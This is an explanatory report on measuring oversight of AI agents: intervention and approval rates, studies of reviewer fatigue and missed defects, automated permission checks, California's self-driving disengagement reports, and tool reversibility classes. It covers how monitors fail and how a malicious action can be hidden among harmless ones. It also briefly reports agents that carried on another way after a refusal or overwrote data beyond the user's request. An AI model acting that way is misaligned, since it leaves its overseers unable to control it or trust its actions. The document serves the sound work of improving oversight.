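They also assume that harm is permanent and that stopping is always safe. A company could use the filter to keep an agent from doing irreparable damage, but it would have to work out separately which damage its staff could repair and how soon they would notice it. Stopping can also cause harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in neither database.

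### What does not carry over

Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance because they have an equation for its motion, but nobody has a similar model of everything that could happen after an agent emails a thousand customers. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by reducing the world to a few facts. This is practical for a small set of file operations but much harder for an agent with a shell and a web browser.

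Even a complete model might not be usable. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a system with only 10,000 states has 100 million pairs to check. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that common ways of approximating a viability kernel can label unsafe states as safe. A company can still apply the recovery condition to parts of its business with simple, known rules, such as its backup schedule.

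Recovery also depends on what other people do after the agent acts. Suppose an agent changes the price of a €500 laptop to €50 at nine in the morning. An employee could correct the price in seconds, but by noon 40 customers have ordered one. The company now has to give up €18,000 or cancel their orders, although the agent made only one call and then stopped. Restoring the shop's database from the night before would remove those orders, but also every legitimate one from that morning. The reachable set therefore has to include what customers, employees and attackers might do, and most of that isn't in any list of the agent's tools. Other people can also make recovery easier. If the first customer to see the price calls the shop at 9:05, the shop may only have to correct the price.

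## Whether human involvement shows that oversight works

Human involvement, such as answering prompts or interrupting runs, is the most visible sign that someone would notice an agent's mistake in time. People disagree about whether more involvement means better oversight.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agents can't be safe without human involvement. A request like "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would and wouldn't allow, and no model can work out what nobody told it. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool an AI model that checks the agent. All 21 agent products they examined keep people involved in security decisions, and 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. They concede that current approval prompts wear people out.

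In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default reviewer for most Claude Code subscribers, arguing that the check is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. If so, how often an agent consults people may not show how well it is supervised.

### Why an intervention rate falls

Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions in January, including 20 harmful ones that the company would want refused. The reviewer saw a prompt for all 20 and refused ten. With no other interventions, the rate was 10 per 1,000 actions. By June the rate has fallen to 5 per 1,000, for which there are several possible explanations:

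| Month and cause | Harmful actions | Shown to the reviewer | Refused | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| June: better agent | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| June: easier tasks | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| June: tired or trusting reviewer | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| June: fewer prompts | 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| June: fewer prompts, plus an automated check that stops 8 actions | 20 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

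The June rate is the same in every case, but the number of harmful actions that nobody stopped ranges from 5 to 15. The rows for a better agent and for easier tasks are identical, so the company would find out which explanation was right only when it gave the agent harder work again.

Products do start asking for permission less often. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in "auto mode", which uses the automated check. Users also choose to see fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Bypassing prompts also contributed to many of the 290 cases of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your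 Files* (2026).

When people intervene less often, success rates can help rule out some explanations. In Anthropic's field study, for example, its staff intervened less while the agent succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. The surest way to tell a better agent from a worse reviewer is to know how many harmful actions the reviewer saw, which researchers can arrange by planting a harmful action themselves.

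### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

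The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Here, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, although Wang, Li and Tian's argument would suggest that people catch what a model misses. Using both people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

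Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem if testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

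There are good reasons to doubt that people would miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, and someone who thinks a test environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command that would alarm them elsewhere. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Before Anthropic published the data, its product lead Cat Wu told the software developer Simon Willison in an interview that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

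The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for the check to catch. Anthropic had reported a worse result in March, with the check missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions its agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, particularly because the check doesn't review some file edits.

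These failures support Wang, Li and Tian's point about missing information. The check can only infer what "clean up" was supposed to cover, which the user already knows. But that knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt. Anthropic's March post says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the August announcement still recommends that people review major changes to live systems themselves.

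The experiment shows that an approved prompt can be very weak evidence of review, though it doesn't give a reliable catch rate for ordinary work. Weak review is also a problem for measuring unattended time. Agent A's prompts divided its hour into stretches averaging five minutes, but this assumes that someone checked the agent at the end of each stretch. If that person reviewed prompts the way the testers did, most harmful actions would still have gone ahead.

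### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to object to, so the same level of attention could produce both figures. If a user would object to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%.

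A user may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. Still, a plan, unlike a request to approve the fortieth shell command, lets people correct the agent's direction before it does any work.

Anthropic also looked at harm in real use by analyzing sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action, so that Anthropic could exclude damage the user had requested.

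Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level. These figures come closer to measuring oversight failure than anything in the tester experiment, because they count actual damage in people's own projects.

However, the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automated ones. The manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm and the automated ones 72, so the automated check would look safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. Equal flagging rates would remove this problem, but Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

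Users also chose their own mode, and people who switched to the automated check may have had different projects or habits. The scores don't show whether anyone repaired the damage. The comparison is evidence against the assumption that manual approval must be safer, but it can't show how much harm the automated check prevents.

### When people refused more often

People did much better in a preregistered experiment, for which the researcher had fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

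One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
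|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions refused per person | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked automatically per person | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The second and third groups saw about the same number of prompts, but the third let more unrequested actions through. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who were asked to approve each action. The difference between people who wrote rules and those who used the model's filter was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

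The rules had little effect because people mostly left decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Yan's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13.6%. The day included only 18 actions, more than a third of them unrequested, so participants had good reason to keep reading the prompts. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which made their task easier than spotting one dangerous shell command after dozens of routine ones.

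Users may also welcome some actions they didn't request. In the first group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many people might want. Comparing people's answers before and during the simulated day gives a better sign of failure. In the group with rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but it's unlikely that all of them did.

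### Can asking more often make review worse?

If prompts use up a reviewer's attention, sending the reviewer more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan had labeled 83 of them as needing approval or deserving to be blocked. An AI model scored every action for risk, and the simulated reviewer saw those that scored above a threshold, so lowering the threshold sent the reviewer more actions.

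The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. After that, each further review makes the reviewer less reliable:

**chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)**

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th review, and one in five from the 65th onward. Turan then looked for the share of actions to review that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

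| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

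Turan says this peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which wasn't fitted to data from real reviewers. If the reviewer never tired, checking every action would be safest. The simulated reviewer is also far better than Anthropic's testers, catching 20% of dangerous actions even when exhausted, while the testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. If reviewers declined as the testers did, skipping harmless prompts could still be worthwhile, but human review would add much less protection at any setting.

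In Yan's experiment, the model's filter removed eight harmless prompts per person, but people then blocked slightly less of the unrequested behavior. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is only weak evidence against fatigue in sessions with hundreds of prompts.

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions were risky. Three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labeled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the most cautious called only 45 safe. Any count of harmful actions therefore depends on which reviewer decides what to refuse.

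### Checking that doesn't find the problem

Even people who check an agent's work may miss its problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three parts. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked, behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the problem.

They gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the basic tests provided. The researchers had warned participants that these tests didn't cover every requirement. They obtained usable results for 71 of these silent defects:

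| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the provided example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

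Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and this wouldn't show up in a log that counts messages and edits.

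Counting checks would also have missed an improvement. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but more of their checks led them to the defect in the second.

A visible failure may also briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task done correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

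These participants were reviewing finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who review code carefully are equally careful about the actions an agent takes while writing it. In their survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for other developers was 67%, too similar to show a real difference. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so even careful code review wouldn't catch it.

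Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since a familiar, harmless command doesn't need a close look. But 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which weakens one possible explanation, that heavy users both hear about more problems and click through more prompts.

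Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, people check the most important actions more carefully, and oversight could be fairly good even when the approval rate is high. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason not to rely on such self-reports alone.

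Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline, but the software would treat those clicks as a considered policy.

### What refusals and interruptions show

People who favor counting interventions can reasonably reply that most of the evidence above concerns approvals, which are not interventions. A person usually has to notice something before refusing a request or interrupting a run.

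A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful. An attentive reviewer refuses 8 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, while an inattentive reviewer refuses one of each:

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per 1,000 prompts | 18 | 2 |
| Approvals per 1,000 prompts | 982 | 998 |

A refusal is nine times as likely to come from the attentive reviewer, but an approval is almost equally likely to come from either.

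Refusals and interruptions can also show what agents do wrong. Anthropic built its set of 52 dangerous actions partly from requests that its employees had denied. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes a user who asked an agent to update a project's README file. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which suggests that the agent had misunderstood or ignored it.

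But Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In the calculation above, more than half of the actions the attentive reviewer refuses are also harmless.

A refusal doesn't always stop the harm. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. An intervention count would include each refusal, even if the agent later did the same thing another way.

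The count also leaves out everything the reviewer missed. To take that into account, a company needs a catch rate:

**catch rate = harmful actions people stopped ÷ harmful actions people had a chance to stop**

The catch rate is the most defensible version of the intervention count because it directly measures part of what determines whether oversight fails. In the June example, the catch rate is 50% with a better agent and 25% with a tired reviewer, although the intervention rates are identical. Yan could likewise compare refusals between groups because everyone's assistant attempted the same seven unrequested actions.

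The catch rate covers only the harmful actions that people had a chance to stop. When the agent in the example sends fewer prompts, the reviewer still refuses 5 of the 10 harmful actions they see, a catch rate of 50%, but another 10 run without anyone seeing them. A company also needs to know what share of harmful actions reach a person, and how many of the others an automated check stops.

One way to measure the catch rate is to plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did. Another is to audit a random sample of approved actions. Suppose reviewers approved 10,000 actions and stopped 25 harmful ones. If an audit of 500 approved actions finds 5 that reviewers should have refused, they probably missed about 100 among all 10,000. The catch rate is then 25 ÷ 125, or about 20%. An audit uses mistakes the agent actually made, but it can miss harm that leaves no trace.

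Both methods need many cases. If a team plants 20 dangerous requests and reviewers catch 5, the measured catch rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. The result also depends on what the team plants, as the range from 8% to 75% across programming tasks shows. A reviewer who spots an obviously destructive command might still approve an email to the wrong customer.

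## What California learned from counting takeovers of self-driving cars

From 2014 until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving. The DMV published the reports every year, in what was probably the longest public trial of counting interventions.

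### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated mode because the car detected a failure of its own technology or the test driver had to take control immediately to keep the car safe. Companies had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road, and state whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended automated mode. They also reported how many miles each car drove in that mode.

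The definition left room for judgment. Waymo (2016), formerly Google's self-driving car project, noted in a filing that drivers also took over to make the ride more comfortable or help traffic flow. Those takeovers don't fit the rule's wording, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains why the rules changed, describes the old requirement as covering any switch out of automated mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

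The reports also left out a growing share of the driving, because companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars with a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Waymo alone drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and September 2025. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the latest reported year, ending in November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly half of those miles had no driver in the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A bill in the California Legislature would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but those cars were still exempt in February 2026.

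### Miles per disengagement

Serious crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that one system has fewer of them than another (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*). Disengagements are far more common, and anyone can score a company by dividing its reported miles by its reported disengagements.

The press first reported the raw counts. An early article carried by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog contrasted the 341 disengagements in Google's first report with the company's plans for a car without a steering wheel. The car's technology failed in 272 of the disengagements, and drivers took over for safety reasons in the other 69.

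Researchers used the rates to compare companies. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) found about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles for both Waymo and Cruise between December 2017 and November 2019, 0.2 for Pony.ai and 0.6 for Zoox. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reported that the lowest rate of any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. It concluded that the reports contained too little information about each event for a safety requirement to set a maximum rate.

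*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts Waymo's rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles into one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. The conversion assumes that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 12 disengagements would otherwise have ended in an accident, but nobody can work out that share from the reports.

### Did disengagements predict crashes?

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews two early estimates of how often a crash followed a disengagement. One study found that a crash followed 0.8% of disengagements in data from 2014 to 2016, and another found one crash for every 178 disengagements in data up to 2017.

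The takeovers may have mattered despite these low figures, because the driver's job was to prevent crashes. If one crash follows 178 takeovers, the drivers may have prevented anywhere from none to 177 others.

It is more informative to start with crashes and check whether they involved a disengagement. Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and found a disengagement in only 24% of them. Most of the crashes were rear-end collisions, and in 41% of the 168 the self-driving car was standing still. A company could have had many such crashes without raising its disengagement count.

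Waymo and Cruise, the two biggest testers, also had similar disengagement rates, but Song and colleagues calculated 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different years, and Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco while Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County, so Cruise's cars may have faced harder streets. If so, neither the disengagement rates nor the crash rates are a fair comparison of the two companies' cars.

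The rate also depended on the drivers. In one study that Song and colleagues cite, people started 25% of the disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) describes another study, which used data up to 2020. Test drivers started 80% of the disengagements in that study, either because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Olsen and Goodrich had found the same problem with robots, whose measured autonomy fell when a distrustful user stepped in early.

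The written descriptions also didn't help much in separating necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. Ward found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports, because companies filled in templates. The DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis". Lin and colleagues argue that the same mistake is likely with other AI systems, since records good enough for monitoring one system can be a poor basis for ranking several.

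### Why a falling rate doesn't show that a car is safer

Comparing a company only with its own past avoids some of these problems, because the roads and reporting habits may stay roughly the same. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that even a steady fall in disengagements can't support a claim about safety. They still consider forecasting disengagements useful for planning tests, and had done so in earlier work with 51 months of Waymo's data.

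They mainly argue that safety during testing depends on the car's driving software, the test driver watching it, and simpler safety systems such as an automatic emergency stop. Improving the software changes how well the other two work. As the car makes fewer mistakes, the test driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, and so becomes less likely to take over when necessary. The remaining mistakes may also be ones that the simpler systems handle badly.

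An invented example shows how this could happen:

| Per million miles | Early software | Later software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the car | 100 | 40 |
| Driver takes over in time | 95 | 30 |
| Emergency system prevents a crash | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes | 1 | 5 |

Disengagements fall by more than two thirds while crashes rise fivefold. The software has improved, but the driver now catches 75% of its mistakes, down from 95%, and the emergency system handles 50% of the rest, down from 80%.

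Zhao and colleagues also point out that an update can make a car worse even when disengagements have been trending down. Suppose a car that averages one disengagement per 60,000 miles gets an update that makes them five times as frequent. The car still has a 43% chance of driving its next 10,000 miles without one. A forecast based on the old trend would be wrong as soon as the car got the update, and the company might not find out for weeks.

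This doesn't prove that falling disengagement rates usually hide growing danger, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that. They suggest that a trend could be stronger evidence if a company tested every update in simulation first and removed irrelevant takeovers from its logs. But a company can't tell from the disengagement rate alone whether a falling rate hides growing danger. A company whose AI agent needs fewer interventions after each model update has the same problem, especially as software reviewers also become less vigilant.

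### What replaced the reports

The rules that the DMV formally proposed in April 2025 would have expanded disengagement reporting, and the industry opposed this. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, warned that the broad definition would make reports inconsistent and lead the public to misinterpret them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, wanted to abolish the reports and argued that counting takeovers could discourage safety drivers from stepping in.

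That last argument is worth taking seriously, even though the companies that made it had an interest in reporting less. If every takeover makes a company look worse, the company has a reason to prefer drivers who wait longer before taking over. Zhao and colleagues had also warned that the measure rewarded companies for improving the number instead of safety.

The California DMV accepted the industry's case, concluding that disengagement reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights". It announced the final rules on April 28, 2026, in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Besides miles driven, companies now have to report:

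- System failures, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until a person drives or retrieves it.
- Hard braking during tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must slow by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.
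- Crashes, in the format that federal regulators use. Deployed cars are now included.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, welcomed the end of disengagement reports but objected to the overall increase in reporting (SVLG, 2025).

San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) was less satisfied. In June 2025, it asked the DMV to keep publishing disengagements and to add the location of each one (SFMTA, 2025). By December it did "not necessarily oppose" replacing them, but it called the new definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" (SFMTA, 2025). It also pointed out that almost no San Francisco streets except freeways have speed limits of 35 mph or more, so the DMV would probably receive no reports of hard braking there. The final rules kept the 35 mph threshold.

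The agency's first objection is strong. Counting only system failures still means counting interventions, but fewer of them. A test driver might take over because the car is about to pull out in front of a truck. Since nothing has broken, the company could decide that this wasn't a malfunction and not report a takeover that prevented a serious crash.

The immobilization reports are a bigger improvement because they show how hard it was to recover from a breakdown. Companies must state how many minutes the car was stuck, what they tried, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. San Francisco's emergency workers had waited as long as 90 minutes for a company's staff to arrive. A count of test drivers' takeovers could not have recorded this, because these cars had no driver.

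### Counting the takeovers that prevented a crash

Waymo had already found a better use for disengagements by simulating what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which reports these simulations, covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020.

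The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover. It runs the software version the car was using to see where the car would have gone. If that path crosses the recorded path of another road user, a second model estimates how that person would have braked or swerved. If the two would still have collided, Waymo estimates how severely.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. The rest prevented 29 contacts, and 18 more contacts actually happened, so drivers prevented about 62% of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. This is a rough estimate of the catch rate and is probably too low, because in many of the actual contacts, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which its driver may have had no chance to prevent.

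The simulated contacts also included most of the worst events. In eight of the 47 contacts, an airbag deployed or would have deployed, and five of those eight appeared only in simulation because the drivers had prevented them. A record of actual crashes would have left out those five.

Waymo's figures also show how much the results depend on what counts as a disengagement. If 29 contacts were less than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Schwall and colleagues counted any switch out of automated mode, whereas Waymo reported about one disengagement per 10,000 miles in California. At the California rate, the Phoenix cars would have had only about 610 disengagements, and 1 in 21 would have led to contact. So the same driving could support a claim that disengagements almost never matter or that they matter quite often.

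Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive. Their model gives each road user one fixed response, but real people react at different speeds, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. Outsiders can't easily check the results because Waymo built the models and holds the data. The simulations also cover only moments when someone took over, so they miss dangerous mistakes that nobody noticed and that happened to cause no harm.

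### Replaying an agent's interventions

A company could do something similar with a software agent:

1. When a person refuses an action or interrupts a run, save the agent's record and a copy of the systems it can change.
2. Restart the agent in an isolated copy with the same model and settings, and let it continue as if nobody had intervened.
3. After a fixed number of tool calls, check whether it has done harm that the responsible people would have refused and couldn't have repaired in time.
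4. Repeat this several times, because the same model can act differently from the same starting point.

Each intervention then counts according to how often its replays end in harm:

**prevented harms = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ**

Here n is the number of interventions, and each p is the share of one intervention's replays that end in harm. Suppose people intervene 200 times in a month. No replays end in harm for 180 interventions, half end in harm for 12 because the agent sometimes detects its own mistake, and all end in harm for the other eight. The interventions prevented about 12 × 0.5 + 8 = 14 harms.

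If people give the agent 100 fewer harmless hints the next month, the intervention rate falls by half, but the number of prevented harms stays at 14. If an audit also finds six harms that people could have stopped but didn't, the catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. A company could also multiply each p by the severity of the harm.

This is easier with software than with cars in one respect, because a company can often copy a database exactly, while Waymo has to model the street. Refused prompts are especially easy to replay because the log contains the exact action the agent tried to take.

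With agents, however, the outcome is much harder to judge. Waymo needs to simulate only a few seconds and check whether two vehicles touch. If an agent adds a security hole to a program, a replay of the next fifty tool calls may look normal. Other people are also harder to simulate. A driver about to hit another car can do little except brake or swerve, but a thousand customers who receive a wrong price by email could respond in many different ways. Somebody would have to judge what they would probably have done, which brings back some of the subjectivity that replaying was supposed to remove.

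Agents also lack a standard unit of exposure like the mile driven. Miles are imperfect, since a mile in San Francisco is harder than a mile on an empty road, but every car uses the same basic controls. An agent's tool call may read a single file or run a script that changes a thousand. A company can compare prevented harms per thousand calls for the same agent on similar work, but comparing that rate across different products would mean little.

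The biggest difference is supervision. A test driver watches one car continuously. In early California reports, drivers took control an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds after the car alerted them to a failure, according to studies that Song and colleagues cite. Someone using a software agent may be in a meeting when it deletes the wrong records, and learn about it the next day. There is then no intervention to replay, so the method works worst for the least supervised agents.

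## Whether reversibility can be judged before an agent acts

Reversibility might let a company sort an agent's possible actions before it runs and require approval for the ones nobody can undo, whereas counting interventions requires a record of the agent at work. But sorting actions this way works only if someone can tell in advance whether people will be able to undo the result.

Zhai and colleagues treat reversibility as simple to judge before an agent acts, since their reversibility ratio depends only on the agent's tools. A skeptic would reply that a tool's reversibility isn't fixed. In the supplier database example, staff could restore an overwritten phone number after six days but not after ten. If many actions are like that, labeling a tool as reversible or irreversible will often be wrong.

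### Five classes for 536 tools

The most detailed attempt to label tools in advance is *Can You Undo It?*, from November 2026. Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, define five classes:

| Class | What people can do afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
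| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the effect nor compensate for it | Never act autonomously |

Of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, 333 were given a draft class of R0 and 115 a draft class of R4, leaving 88 in the three classes between. A tool's class reflects the worst thing it can do, but rules can lower the class of a particular call if its arguments limit it to something safer. Any call the software doesn't recognize counts as R4.

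Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed, and left two undecided for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the draft class for 75 of the other 148 tools. They were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six. Agreement varied widely between classes:

| Draft class | Tools rated | Review gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
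| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

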